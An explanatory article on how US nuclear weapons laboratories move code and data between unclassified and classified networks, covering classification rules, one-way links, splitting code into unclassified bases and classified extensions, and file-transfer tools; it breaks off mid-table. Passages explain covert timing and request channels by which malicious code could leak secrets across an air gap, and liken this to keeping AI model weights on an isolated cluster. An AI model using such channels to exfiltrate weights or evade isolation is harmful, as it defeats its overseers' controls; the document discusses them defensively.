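# Moving code and data between unclassified and classified computers at nuclear weapons laboratories, and what it implies for isolated AI training

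## The two sides of weapons-laboratory computing

Three national laboratories design and maintain the nuclear weapons of the United States: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, mainly in New Mexico. The Department of Energy oversees them through its National Nuclear Security Administration. Each laboratory runs two sets of computers, one classified and one unclassified. Only the classified computers are allowed to hold nuclear weapon secrets, and no ordinary network connects them to the outside world. Many of the unclassified computers can reach the internet.

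Programmers write much of the laboratories' simulation software on the unclassified side, where they can easily work with outside collaborators and use outside software. The software then has to run on the classified side, where the weapon data are, and some of the results have to come back out. The laboratories treat inward transfers, which move files from the unclassified to the classified side, very differently from outward transfers, which move files the other way.

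### What the laboratories compute

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Since then the laboratories have relied on simulation to judge how ageing weapons would behave. According to The Next Platform (2015), a trade publication on large-scale computing, they need large machines to see, at high resolution, what happens to weapons and their materials over time and in different conditions. *High-Performance Computing at Los Alamos* (Mohd-Yusof, 2011) divides the weapons work into a daily load of relatively small calculations, which run for days to weeks, and large, typically three-dimensional calculations, which run for weeks to months.

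A weapons calculation needs a code, tables of physical data and a description of the weapon. The indictment in *United States of America vs. Wen Ho Lee* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 1999), a case about files copied at Los Alamos, defines all three in a glossary. The source code models how high explosive burns, how material flows, how neutrons and radiation travel, and how fusion proceeds. The data files give the properties of materials, such as the pressure of a metal at a given temperature and density, or the chance that a neutron sets off a fission. The input deck specifies the object to simulate. For a weapon, it typically contains the exact dimensions, the materials and their condition just before detonation, so it is close to a blueprint. The indictment lists classified codes and decks, but also unclassified data tables, unclassified routines for reading them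 and a complete unclassified program for comparing bomb tests with predictions.

Much of the laboratories' computing has nothing to do with weapons. Mohd-Yusof listed unclassified studies of HIV's family tree, magnetic fields in plasma and nanowires, all run on Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that had been the fastest in the world. Los Alamos also funds a separate programme of entirely unclassified computing, for which any of its scientists can compete. Which side is larger depends on whether one counts computing power or machines. By Mohd-Yusof's figures, the classified machines at Los Alamos had about eight times the computing power of the unclassified ones in 2011. At Sandia, Rarick (2007), in *Network Operations at Sandia National Laboratories*, counted more than 28,900 machines on two unclassified networks and some 4,900 classified machines, of which about 1,100 were not on any network.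 Presumably most of the unclassified machines were office desktops.

### Classified information and who may see it

The legal category behind this division is Restricted Data. US federal regulations (eCFR) define it as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category. The category is based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that the act gives the department authority over Restricted Data across the whole government.

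New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified from the start, until the department's Director of the Office of Classification rules on it. A simulation can therefore produce classified output before anyone has looked at it. Other national security information becomes classified when an official decides so under a presidential order. Restricted Data also never becomes public automatically with age.

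Restricted Data comes in three levels, according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably cause:

- Top Secret: "exceptionally grave damage" to national security.
- Secret: "serious damage" to national security.
- Confidential: "undue risk to the common defense and security".

Los Alamos weapon designers in the 1990s worked mostly with information at the middle classification level. According to the indictment, Secret Restricted Data was the most closely guarded information their division routinely used.

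A person needs a clearance to see any of it. The Department of Energy has two of its own, which it calls access authorizations. An L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, while a Q clearance also covers the higher levels. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* compares the background investigation for a Q with the one for a Top Secret clearance elsewhere in government. It adds that even Secret Restricted Data requires a Q, because the department considers it more sensitive than ordinary national security information.

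A clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. Under the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), the order that governs clearances, the person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires the particular information, and must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Only US citizens aged 18 or over can hold a clearance, with rare and limited exceptions for foreigners whose skills the department urgently needs. The order also forbids processing clearances for convenience or to build a pool of cleared employees in advance. So a laboratory cannot remove the boundary between its unclassified and classified computing by clearing every programmer and moving all the work to the classified side.

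A derivative classifier still has to decide whether a given file is classified. Derivative classifiers make no new policy. They apply decisions that the department has already written down, usually in a classification guide, which states topic by topic what is classified and at what level. Under the eCFR, they may classify only in subjects where they have working expertise, and they must repeat their training every two years. A classifier who finds no applicable guidance must send the question up to the Director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to answer if existing guidance settles it and 90 days if the information is new. Until the answer comes, everyone must protect the file as at least Secret.

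Two of the rules that derivative classifiers apply complicate work with computer files. Under the rule on association, two unclassified facts can make a classified statement when combined in a particular way. Under the rule on compilation, a large collection of similar unclassified items can become classified because of its selection, arrangement or completeness. A reviewer who checks files one at a time and finds each harmless can therefore miss classified information that the files reveal together.

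### The networks

Livermore's computing centre, Livermore Computing, publishes a list of what each of its zones may hold. The table below relies mainly on Mohd-Yusof's 2011 account for Los Alamos and on the laboratory's own visitor and access pages for Sandia.

| Network | Side | What it may hold | Who may use it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore: Collaboration Zone | Unclassified | Unclassified files, including export-controlled ones; no controlled nuclear or naval propulsion information | Staff and collaborators, including foreign nationals; mostly open to login from the public internet |
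| Livermore: Restricted Zone | Unclassified | The same, plus controlled nuclear and naval propulsion information that is sensitive but unclassified | A smaller group with separate login tokens, over a private network connection |
| Livermore: Secure Computing Facility | Classified | Up to Secret Restricted Data | Users with a Q clearance for Secret Restricted Data, over classified networks only |
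| Los Alamos: turquoise | Unclassified | Unclassified files; no export-controlled code or data | Staff and outside partners, from the internet through a gateway |
| Los Alamos: yellow | Unclassified | Unclassified files, including export-controlled ones | Staff, behind a firewall; foreign nationals need special approval |
| Los Alamos: red | Classified | Classified and unclassified files | Users with a Q clearance, from classified machines |
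| Sandia Restricted Network | Unclassified | Unclassified files | Staff and approved visitors; remote login through a gateway |
| Sandia Classified Network | Classified | Classified files | Users with a Q clearance and a need-to-know; no off-site access |

A "restricted" network at a weapons laboratory is usually unclassified, even though Restricted Data is classified. The label means only that the laboratory controls the network more tightly than its most open machines. Livermore's Restricted Zone, the Restricted Enclave at Los Alamos and the Restricted Region at Sandia all belong to what Livermore Computing describes as one restricted unclassified network space, and none of them may hold Restricted Data.

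Abbreviations add to the confusion. Mohd-Yusof gave "Secure Restricted Network", or SRN, as another name for the classified red network at Los Alamos. In the same year, Haskell (2011), telling university partners how to reach a Sandia cluster, used the same name and initials for Sandia's unclassified network. The colours at Los Alamos have also changed, and the current access guide from Livermore Computing puts both the Collaborative and the Restricted Enclave under turquoise. Checking whether a network is classified is therefore safer than relying on its name.

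Livermore split its unclassified side into a Collaboration Zone and a Restricted Zone so that it could let more people in. Livermore Computing's *Bulletin 465* announced easier outside access, including for nationals of countries that the US government treats as sensitive, and the new Restricted Zone for files that need extra protection. According to Livermore Computing's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*, users on a Restricted Zone machine may log in to the Collaboration Zone, but nobody may log in the other way.

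The classified networks are isolated from everything unclassified, but they connect to one another. A user with the right accounts can log in from a classified machine at Livermore to Crossroads and Tycho, two classified machines at Los Alamos.

The laboratories also try to keep the two sides similar. *Red Storm Infrastructure*, a paper on a Sandia supercomputer with connections to both networks, notes that any service on the unclassified network would generally appear on the classified one too. Livermore Computing's *Access Prerequisites* says that many resources are replicated across its zones. So a programmer can write and test code on one side and reasonably hope that it will run on the other.

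### Why the two directions differ

An inward transfer poses little risk to secrecy, because the file is supposed to be unclassified already and the classified side is allowed to hold unclassified files. The main risk is that the file does harm once it arrives. For example, malicious code in a program could corrupt results or destroy data.

Moving a file from a classified computer to an unclassified one can release a secret. A file of harmless timing figures can look much the same to somebody outside the field as one that contains a dimension of a real weapon. A release also can't be undone once someone has read the secret, whereas an administrator can delete a bad program and restore the damaged files from a backup.

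Livermore's file transfer service moves files into the secure network automatically, usually within 15 minutes, but releases them to the open network only after a derivative classifier has approved them. Livermore Computing attributes the difference to the need to verify that "only unclassified content moves from the secure to the open network".

The inward risk gets less attention than it deserves, though Livermore has acted on it even between its two unclassified zones. When it set them up, Livermore Computing barred Restricted Zone users from running any program on storage the two zones share. The ban also covered input decks, which look like data, because many of them are "effectively scripts", or lists of commands that a computer will carry out.

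Malicious code on a sealed network cannot send data out by itself, but it could hide classified data in an ordinary results file that a person later carries out. If a laboratory is careless about what it lets in, outgoing files become harder to review.

### How a one-way link works

A one-way link, or data diode, is a connection that can carry data in only one direction. The usual design is a single optical fibre with a light source only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end, so no data can travel back. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it relies on software rules, which an administrator can get wrong or an intruder can change. To reverse a one-way link, someone would have to physically install different hardware.

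The drawback of a one-way link is that the receiver cannot reply. In an ordinary file transfer, the sender breaks the file into packets, the receiver acknowledges those that arrive, and the sender repeats the ones that went missing. TCP, the internet's standard protocol for this, does not start sending a file until the other end has answered, so a one-way link needs a server on each side. The sending server accepts the file in the ordinary way and then transmits it across the link at a fixed rate, with numbered packets, checksums and some repetition. The receiving server uses the numbers and checksums to detect missing or damaged packets and can often rebuild them from the repeated data, but it cannot request another copy. Livermore's users therefore get no notice when a file has crossed the link and have to log in on the classified side to check.

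Any signal whose timing the classified side controls can carry a message, even a bare "received". A malicious program there could send each acknowledgement either promptly or slightly late, so that each one carries one bit. At 1,000 acknowledgements a second, that makes 86.4 million bits a day, or about 10.8 megabytes, which is a great deal of text. Having no return path at all avoids the need to decide how small a leak is acceptable.

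A one-way link into the classified side only prevents secrets from leaking out. Malicious programs can still enter through it, so somebody has to check what is sent.

An AI developer can have the same arrangement if it keeps a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, on an isolated cluster with no ordinary connection to the outside, while its engineers write the training code elsewhere. The code has to go into the cluster, where it could do harm, and logs and results have to come out, possibly carrying some of the weights with them.

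## Deciding which code is written on which side

Before code crosses to the classified side, its programmers have to decide whether they may write it on the unclassified side. A simulation's source code, input decks, data tables and output differ greatly in sensitivity, so a single decision for the whole simulation would be either unsafe or wasteful.

### The parts of a simulation

Much of the source code solves equations that any physics student can look up. The flow of rock and water in an asteroid strike obeys the same laws as the flow of metal in a weapon. Even so, according to NNSA's *Advanced Simulation and Computing National Code Strategy* (2009), an unclassified description of a weapons code can only list the physics that such a code may include: hydrodynamics (the flow of materials), radiation transport, fission, thermonuclear burn, high-explosive burn, and instabilities and mixing.

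Source code becomes sensitive when programmers put into it something they learned from weapons. The clearest case is a "knob", an adjustable parameter used where nobody understands the physics well enough. Users set it so that the simulation reproduces old nuclear tests, so anyone who reads the value learns something about those tests. The indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico lists a code for calculating the yield of a primary, the first stage of a weapon. That code contained factors fitted to tested weapons and was Secret Restricted Data, while a code for studying how a primary implodes was only Confidential.

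Input decks for weapons are classified because they typically contain details that the U.S. Department of Energy treats as sensitive. Its *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet that helps officials recognise nuclear secrets, lists dimensions, amounts of nuclear fuel and the materials of weapon parts. But a deck's format doesn't show whether it is sensitive. One archive in the indictment held 42 unclassified files on explosively formed penetrators, which are conventional charges that turn a metal plate into a projectile, and 13 Confidential files that described a class of primaries.

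The data tables can contain both unclassified and classified values. They include equations of state, which tabulate pressure and energy, and opacities, which measure how strongly a material absorbs radiation. Under the eCFR, the properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure are presumed unclassified. Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are presumed classified if they are useful mainly for designing or analysing weapons. A full table for plutonium can therefore be classified except for one corner. The indictment describes some equation-of-state and opacity tables as classified, but not the neutron-reaction tables it mentions, called cross sections.

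A run's output is as sensitive as what it reveals about the input. Three images from simulations of a primary were enough to make an archive of otherwise unclassified files Confidential. Yield and emitted radiation are also sensitive, so a run can produce a secret that appears in none of its input files.

### One code, two copies, or a base and an extension

The simplest arrangement is to write all the code on the classified side. This avoids the work of sorting files and the risk of sorting one wrongly, and programmers can try each change on a real design immediately. But every programmer needs a Q clearance and has to work without the internet, and most outside experts cannot contribute.

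Writing everything on the classified side also encourages overclassification, which means treating information as classified when it is not, or at too high a level. A textbook routine does not become secret because someone typed it on a classified machine, but getting it out takes a review, so it is likely to stay there while someone outside writes it again. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) listed "When in doubt, classify" first among the department's working practices. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) counts overclassifying as a form of misclassifying. That rule probably has limited effect, because releasing a secret is irreversible, while holding back a harmless file mostly just inconveniences a colleague.

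A team can instead keep a copy of the code on each side and develop the two separately. Uncleared and cleared programmers can then change their own copies freely, but the copies diverge, and someone has to merge them whenever one side needs the other's improvements.

Suppose programmers make 40 changes a month to the unclassified copy and 10 to the classified copy. A merge after one month involves 400 pairs of changes that might conflict. A merge after six months involves 14,400 pairs (240 times 60), while six monthly merges would have involved only 2,400 in total. Most pairs touch different parts of the code and don't conflict, but resolving each real conflict takes someone who understands both changes. That person has to work on the classified side, because the merged copy contains classified code, and can't simply show the conflict to the uncleared programmer who wrote the unclassified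 change.

NNSA had a similar complaint about duplication between laboratories. In 2009, it rated maintaining a broad range of codes at each laboratory as a high risk, partly because the maintenance costs would become unsustainable. It planned to consolidate about 14 codes into seven and stop adding new physics to the older ones, so that programmers would not have to make the same improvement several times.

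Splitting the code into a base and an extension avoids most of the merging. The base is a complete, unclassified program that runs by itself, and the extension is a separate set of classified files that adds to the base without editing it. The base needs defined places where other code can plug in. For example, it might call a function that takes a metal's temperature, pressure and deformation and returns the stress the metal can bear. The base includes an ordinary version of this function, and the build on the classified side substitutes another. The extension may refer to the base but not the reverse, so a new version of the base can arrive by inward transfer and replace the old one whole.

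This layout has drawbacks. Someone has to design the plug-in points in advance, and weapon designers may need one that no unclassified problem calls for, so its presence in the base would hint at what the extension does. An error in the base affects every program that uses it. NNSA wanted the laboratories to share physics modules, but cautiously, because it relied on checking two independently developed nuclear performance codes against each other. If cleared programmers patch the base on the classified side because that is quicker, there will again be two copies of the code.

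An unclassified base with a classified extension still looks like the best choice when the classified part is small and mostly data. If a physics package has no use outside weapons, there is nothing to put in a base, and the team might as well write the package on the classified side.

### SAGE, RAGE and the Crestone Project

The Crestone Project at Los Alamos developed unclassified and classified codes side by side. Weaver and Gittings, in *Massively Parallel Simulations with DOE's ASCI Supercomputers*, put its 2003 budget at about $8.5 million and its staff at the equivalent of about 25 full-time people. Its unclassified code SAGE calculates the flow of several materials on a mesh of cells, splitting cells where conditions change sharply and merging them again where they don't. RAGE, also unclassified, uses SAGE as a base and adds a package for energy carried by radiation, along with better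 tools for setup and graphics.

Gittings, who worked for the defence contractor SAIC, developed SAGE outside the laboratory to study underwater shock waves many kilometres from a nuclear explosion. Weaver, a Los Alamos physicist on assignment in San Diego, tried it in the early 1990s on unclassified samples of the laboratory's problems, and his group then gave Gittings a contract. This probably would not have happened if the laboratory had kept all such work on the classified side. By the time of their paper, the team did most of its development on Apple Macintosh computers and uploaded new versions directly to supercomputers.

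An unclassified code can also attract users who find its faults. The Crestone codes had two to three dozen users inside and outside Los Alamos, which Weaver and Gittings considered a lot for such specialised software. Developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own code, so Weaver and Gittings relied mainly on these users' comparisons of the codes with experiments.

They describe the project's classified codes only by the size of their runs, because they are not allowed to discuss the physics or the algorithms. They also don't say whether those codes build on SAGE or RAGE. Crestone shows that one team can develop both kinds of code, but it is therefore weaker evidence that a classified extension on an unclassified base works well.

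Livermore's newer codes are more clearly modular. The Exascale Computing Project, a Department of Energy programme that prepared software for the largest computers, describes a family of them that shares Livermore's open-source library Axom. Axom handles tasks such as error messages, storing simulation data in memory, reading and writing files, and coordinating the physics packages. MARBL, a code for fusion and pulsed-power experiments, is built on Axom and offers several options for every major type of physics. The project presents this design as a way to share components between programs, not to separate classified work from unclassified. Still, a code with interchangeable physics packages already has the plug-in points that a classified extension needs.

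### Sorting the files of a strength model

Suppose a team wants to add a material-strength model to a hydrodynamics code that has an unclassified base and a classified extension. The task is realistic, since Weaver and Gittings listed the strength package as one of two areas of their codes that needed improvement.

Plain hydrodynamics treats a metal as a fluid, which resists compression but changes shape freely. A strength model adds the metal's resistance to changing shape. At each time step, the code calculates what the shape-changing stress *s* would be if the metal deformed elastically, like a spring. If the size of this stress, |*s*|, is no greater than the yield stress *Y*, the most the metal can withstand before it deforms permanently, the code keeps *s*. Otherwise it replaces *s* with *s* × *Y*/|*s*|.

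The team might sort its files like this:

| File | Side | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strength routine with published equations | Unclassified | Engineers use the same equations for car crashes |
| Changes that let the flow calculation use the new stresses | Unclassified | They belong to the base, and a classified version would create a second copy |
| Constants for copper and aluminium | Unclassified | They come from published experiments |
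| Input deck for a copper cylinder hitting a wall | Unclassified | The object has nothing to do with a weapon |
| Constants for plutonium under weapon conditions | Classified | They are useful mainly for weapon design |
| Routine with a factor fitted to a nuclear test | Classified | The factor reveals something about the test |
| Input deck for a real weapon | Classified | It contains dimensions and materials |
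| Output from the weapon deck | Classified | It may reveal the design or its performance, so it stays there unless a review clears it |
| Notes on why weapon designers want the model | Classified | They may connect an unclassified routine with a weapon part |

The team can't decide on its own which code is unclassified. Under the rules Sinkula sets out, anyone who creates a document in a potentially classified subject area must have a derivative classifier review it. It makes sense to ask the classifier before writing the code, because if the classifier objects afterwards, the file may already be in backups and emails on the unclassified side. Even if the classifier decides the code is unclassified, it must pass a separate process before Los Alamos can release it.

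### Stand-in test problems

The team has no real design to run on the unclassified side, so it tests the new model on substitute problems, some of which have exact solutions. In the Noh problem, gas flows inward at a uniform speed and a shock wave travels out from the centre. The Sedov problem is a blast from a single point, and a Marshak wave is radiation moving into cold material and heating it. Weaver and Gittings checked SAGE against the exact solution to the Noh problem.

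Other stand-ins can be compared with measurements. Users of SAGE and RAGE simulated laboratory experiments in which a shock wave hits a curtain or cylinder of dense gas. RAGE and codes from Livermore and the British weapons laboratory all agreed well with data from another set of experiments on supersonic jets.

Problems like these are good for finding a mistake in one piece of physics, but much worse for finding mistakes in how the pieces work together. The six kinds of physics on NNSA's list form 15 pairs, and adding strength as a seventh makes 21 pairs. A problem with an exact answer usually covers only one or two kinds, because more complicated problems rarely have exact answers.

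Testing with stand-ins also leaves parts of the code and its data unchecked. For example, a metal loses its strength when it melts, so the code should set its yield stress to zero. If the programmer forgets this, the copper test will still pass, because a cylinder that hits a wall at a few hundred metres per second stays largely solid. The mistake would then first appear in a weapon calculation, unless somebody thought to test a faster impact that melts the copper. Tests with copper also can't find a wrong entry in the plutonium table.

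Unclassified test problems can more easily imitate the size of classified ones. In one set of unclassified runs that Weaver and Gittings tabulate, the largest used up to 181 million cells and took 91 days. A classified simulation of a weapon's second stage used about 100 million cells in 2000. The simulation of a full weapon in 2001 used up to 500 million, and the team ran it as a series of jobs of up to 96 hours each. Many jobs stopped early, for "literally hundreds of differing reasons". Some of those reasons were presumably faults of a new machine, but better unclassified stand-ins would probably not have prevented all the rest.

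Testing with a stand-in that has the shape, materials and timing of a weapon would expose more faults. But the stand-in would also reveal more about the real design, and if it revealed enough, a classification reviewer would have to classify it. The last round of testing has to take place on the classified side, however good the stand-ins are.

### Classification by combination

Even if the team sorts every file correctly, the rules on association and compilation still apply to what the files reveal together. The department's guidance on computer codes has treated the names of weapon design codes as unclassified, but has classified the fact that a particular unclassified code is useful for weapon design. The strength routine and the general statement that weapons codes simulate metals are both harmless, but a note that designers use this routine for a particular component may not be.

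Sinkula warns that such links can arise in email, when a recipient adds a comment to an unclassified message. The same can happen in a bug report, a source code comment or a commit message. Sorting the code files carefully won't prevent such links if nobody checks this text too.

The rule on compilation could apply to the team's test problems. Suppose the unclassified test folder grows over ten years to 200 input decks. None of them describes a weapon, but together their metals, thicknesses and speeds might show which conditions the designers care about. Somebody should therefore review the whole folder periodically, as well as each new deck.

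Under what Sinkula calls the "Keystone Principle", nobody may divide classified information into components that are all unclassified. For example, a team could not put a weapon part's radius in one file, its thickness in another and its material in a third, keep all three on the unclassified side, and recombine them in the classified build.

A base with an extension follows this principle as long as the classified part stays whole on the classified side. But it limits how far a team can shrink the extension by making the base more general. If the base had a plug-in point for every peculiarity of the classified code, with only the numbers missing, the list of plug-in points could itself describe the weapon.

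## Moving code and data in

Once a classifier has decided that the strength model is unclassified, somebody still has to move its files to the classified side and make sure they all arrive unchanged. Livermore publishes a detailed manual for these transfers. Livermore's users send individual files when they need them, while Sandia designed a tool that copies a whole code repository across every time a programmer changes it.

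### Livermore's File Interchange Service

Livermore's service has four servers. Two are on the unclassified side, in the Collaboration Zone and the Restricted Zone. The other two are on the classified side, in the Secure Computing Facility and on a separate network called iSNSI.

A new user needs a working account on at least one unclassified and one classified machine. On the application form, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), applicants give their clearance, a contact in the programme they work for, and an approved plan for classified access with its expiry date. For inward transfers, the form requires only one signature, a computer coordinator's. Inward accounts never expire, but users must renew outward accounts every year. In practice, a programmer without a classified account has to give the files to a cleared colleague to send.

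To send a file, the user connects to the unclassified server with FTP or SFTP, two standard file-transfer protocols. The user logs in with a PIN and a code from a security token, then copies the file into a directory named TO. The server refuses connections from outside the laboratory, even over a private network connection, so someone working from home has to log in to an on-site machine and send the file from there.

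The service scans the TO directories periodically and queues new files within 5 minutes. It then sends them over the one-way link in batches and puts each file in its owner's FROM directory on the classified server. According to Livermore Computing, files typically arrive within 10 to 15 minutes.

The user then logs in on the classified side, opens the FROM directory and copies the file to the machine they want. Livermore Computing's *Quick Start Guide* advises users to check for the file after about 10 minutes and refresh the display until it appears. Users should delete their files from the server once they have copied them, and the server purges any remaining files after several days.

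With no reviewer involved, each user is responsible for guarding against viruses and other malicious programs and for checking that a file contains what they meant to send.

### Why tape is still in use

Livermore used to move all its files by tape. Livermore Computing's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual* of 2006 required two people to perform and witness every inward transfer. Two operators did this on weekdays, but usually only one was on duty at weekends. A user who urgently needed a file on a Saturday could phone the operations office and walk to Building 453 to serve as the second person. Each file had to be smaller than 2 gigabytes, and each server had 36 gigabytes of disk space in total.

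Livermore Computing later made the one-way link the default, initially with limits of 10 gigabytes per file and 20 gigabytes for everything a user sent at one time. It also extended the link to iSNSI. The current service has no fixed limit on file size, but the fast route has a capacity of 1 terabyte and the tape route 3 terabytes.

Tape is still the only way to move data out of the classified side, so Livermore has to keep the tape equipment and operators anyway. For inward transfers, Livermore Computing recommends tape only for very large, one-time loads. To send a 2.5-terabyte library of unclassified test results over the link, for example, a team would have to split it into at least three parts and empty the server after each one. The team would also delay other users, because the link carries batches in the order they joined the queue.

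The usual arrival time of 10 to 15 minutes presumably doesn't apply to such loads. To carry a full terabyte in 15 minutes, the link would have to run at about 1.1 gigabytes a second. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take two and a half hours. Tape transfers generally take up to 4 hours, so tape may not be much slower for very large loads.

Tape seems to have become slower for small files since 2006, when most transfers took less than an hour. Operators decide when to write a tape based on how many files are waiting and how old they are. Most files now go over the link, so a tape probably takes longer to fill. At the time Livermore made the link its default, inward tape transfers also took place only during working hours.

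Carrying disks or tapes by hand has remained common elsewhere in the US government. DISA (2025), the US military's information technology agency, announced approval of a faster route for its software developers, who had often had to burn CDs by hand. An office of the National Security Agency sets the security requirements for systems that move data between networks of different classification. But Bachicha (2022) told other laboratory staff in *Birds of a Feather* that the national laboratories' problems differ from those of the usual customer for such systems. That may be one reason Sandia has built several of its own.

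### Copying a whole repository

A team that uses Livermore's service has to keep its unclassified and classified code in sync itself. If it changes the unclassified code 40 times a month, someone has to send and install 40 updates, or the classified copy falls out of date.

*Building an FTP guard* (Sands, 1998) described the same difficulty for engineers at Sandia, whose classified designs included unclassified components. If Sandia stored a component on both networks, someone had to keep the copies synchronised. If it stored the component only on the unclassified network, the engineers had to bring it in whenever they needed it, on tape or through a guard, a computer that controls what passes between two networks.

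Sandia's guard ran on a computer with what was then the second-highest US government security rating. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *File Transfer Protocol Guard Version 1.5*, the guard moved files only inward and looked to users like an FTP proxy, an ordinary server that passes files on.

Sands also showed how to extend the guard so that a user on the classified side could choose from the files available on the unclassified side. This would be convenient, but each choice would send information to the unclassified side. A malicious program that requested one of 1,024 files could send 10 bits with each request (2^10 = 1,024). Sands recognised that the extension would introduce this covert channel, or hidden route for information, and that Sandia would need a way to deal with it.

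A later Sandia tool, Autodiode, doesn't have this problem, because every transfer starts on the unclassified side. Sandia National Laboratories' *GitLab Autodiode Project*, a poster from 2020, explains how it copies projects between servers running GitLab, a program that stores code and records every change to it:

1. A programmer adds a configuration file to the unclassified repository, naming the project and the networks that should receive a copy.
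2. When anyone pushes a change, meaning that they upload it to the repository, a script alerts a program called the Sender.
3. The Sender exports the whole project as a single compressed archive. With it goes a manifest, a file that describes the transfer. The Sender then puts both on the one-way link.
4. A program called the Receiver, on the other side, finds the archive and uses the manifest to look up which project it belongs to. It then replaces the old copy of that project with the new one.

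The copy on the classified side, "MyApp-base", is read-only. The classified code goes into a separate project that builds on it, which the poster calls "MyApp-extension". The same division into a base and an extension would suit the strength model.

Nobody can edit the read-only copy of the program, so it has no changes of its own to merge, and the Receiver can replace the whole project without overwriting anybody's work.

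Sending the whole project each time uses more capacity than sending only the changes, but a lost transfer does less harm. If the Sender sent only changes and one went missing, later ones might not apply to the copy on the other side. When it sends the whole project, the next push supplies whatever was missing. However, an old archive could arrive late and replace a newer copy. The Receiver could prevent this by comparing version numbers, though Sandia doesn't mention such a check.

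Read-only copies are less convenient for cleared programmers. Someone who finds a mistake in the base while running a weapon calculation has to fix it on the unclassified side and wait for the corrected copy.

It isn't clear how widely Sandia used Autodiode. In 2020, its developers were still waiting for GitLab servers on some of the higher-level networks. They hadn't yet added support for Git LFS, which stores large files outside the main repository, so big data tables might not have been copied with the code. The tool also didn't copy the discussions that programmers attach to their changes.

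The poster's sample configuration lists two transfer routes. One, "owl", is evidently a one-way link, and the other, "rafts2", is a service with its own web address. Three years later, in *Advanced Simulation and Computing DevOps Unified Environment at Sandia National Laboratories*, Strack and Warnock (2023) named "Auto-RAFTS" among the joint efforts to give Sandia's 31 code teams a common set of tools, but didn't explain what it was. Going by the name, Auto-RAFTS probably automated transfers through rafts2, and it may have replaced Autodiode.

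Sandia doesn't appear to have published anything later about either tool. The wider Sandia programme did continue, since the agenda of NLIT (2025), a conference for the national laboratories' computing staff, included a talk on how the programme was making its software more secure. There is no public record of how well Autodiode worked, so the case for it rests on its design.

### How transfers go wrong

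The most common faults are probably mundane ones, such as renamed files. Livermore's service replaces every character in a file name with an underscore unless it is a letter, a digit or a dot inside the name. In the 2006 manual's example, `.t-e+s$t.n"ame3` arrives as `_t_e_s_t.n_ame3`. A build script that looks for `flow-update.f90` and finds only `flow_update.f90` will stop with an error. A script that processes every file matching a pattern could do worse and skip the renamed files without reporting an error. Two files called `test-1` and `test_1` would also end up with the same name.

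The service can't handle directories either, so a programmer can't send a folder of source code directly. A TAR archive solves both problems, because it is a single file that contains many others along with their names and directories. The service may rename the archive, but it doesn't change the names inside.

Files can also arrive out of order, because the link preserves the order of batches but not of the files within them. If the service scans the TO directory while a user is still uploading, some files could go in one batch and the rest in the next. Someone who built the program between the two batches would combine new code with old data. An archive prevents this as well, because the user receives either the whole set or nothing.

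An archive can still arrive damaged, for example if FTP's text mode changes the characters that mark the ends of lines. This is harmless in a text file but can ruin an archive, so Livermore Computing requires binary mode for archives.

A checksum, a short number calculated from every byte of a file, detects such damage because even a small change to the file almost certainly produces a different number. The sender calculates it before the transfer, the recipient recalculates it afterwards, and the two numbers should match. Even comparing file sizes catches some faults. In the 2006 manual's sample session, a file of 45,231 bytes goes in and one of 193,456 bytes comes out. This is presumably a careless mistake in the illustration, but in a real transfer the mismatch would mean that something had gone badly wrong.

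A manifest can also list every file that should be in the transfer, with its size and checksum. The recipient can then tell if a file is missing, which a checksum of the files that arrived can't show. But the list has to come from somewhere other than the archive. If a programmer forgets to pack a file and then makes the manifest from the archive's contents, the manifest will omit that file too.

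Neither check helps if the files never arrive. Users of Livermore's tape route get an email on the unclassified side confirming that their files have arrived, but users of the fast link get no notice. When Livermore made the link its default, it told users to call its helpline if a file hadn't appeared within 15 minutes.

Grzybowski and Morse (2023), in *The Secure Container Image Mirror*, faced the same problem when they automated transfers between two Sandia networks, which they don't name. Their system copies container images, which package a program with the other software it needs. They compare the problem to the puzzle of two generals who must attack a fort together but can communicate only through unreliable messengers. However many messages they exchange, whoever sent the last one can't be certain it arrived. The sender on a one-way link is worse off, because no reply can come back.

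The sender can send a file more than once in case an attempt fails. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of failure, three attempts would all fail one time in a million. But a broken link could stop three attempts made within the same hour, so it is better to space them out. Grzybowski and Morse planned to upload images again from time to time for this reason.

Their system packs each image into an archive with a file of details such as its name and destination, and adds a keyed checksum for both. Anyone can calculate an ordinary checksum, but a keyed one requires a secret that only the two ends know, so it also helps detect tampering.

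Hundreds of transfers for six teams produced no observed cases of image corruption. Delays were a bigger problem. The median transfer took about three and a half minutes, but when the link was working badly a transfer could take up to two and a half days. On the sending side, most interruptions came from other services the system relied on. The transfer service was back within five minutes of an error, but the software that stores the images took an average of seven hours to restore. Some images were also lost when that software was working badly. Judging by this one system, checksums are worth using because they take little effort, but a team is more likely to need a way to notice that a file is late or missing.

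### Sending the strength model

Suppose a cleared programmer at Livermore wants to send the first version of the strength model to the classified side. The team has five unclassified files, 290 kilobytes in all. If she sent them loose, she would lose the directories and three of the five names would change:

| File | Size | Name on arrival if sent loose |
|---|---|---|
| `src/strength-model.f90` | 60 KB | `strength_model.f90` |
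| `src/flow-update.f90` | 210 KB | `flow_update.f90` |
| `data/copper.dat` | 4 KB | `copper.dat` |
| `data/aluminium.dat` | 4 KB | `aluminium.dat` |
| `tests/copper-cylinder.in` | 12 KB | `copper_cylinder.in` |

She therefore packs them into an archive called `strength1.tar`, a name that the service will leave alone. She includes a manifest made from the repository's own list of files, and saves the archive's checksum in a second file, `strength1.sum`. The morning might then go like this:

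| Time | Side | What happens |
|---|---|---|
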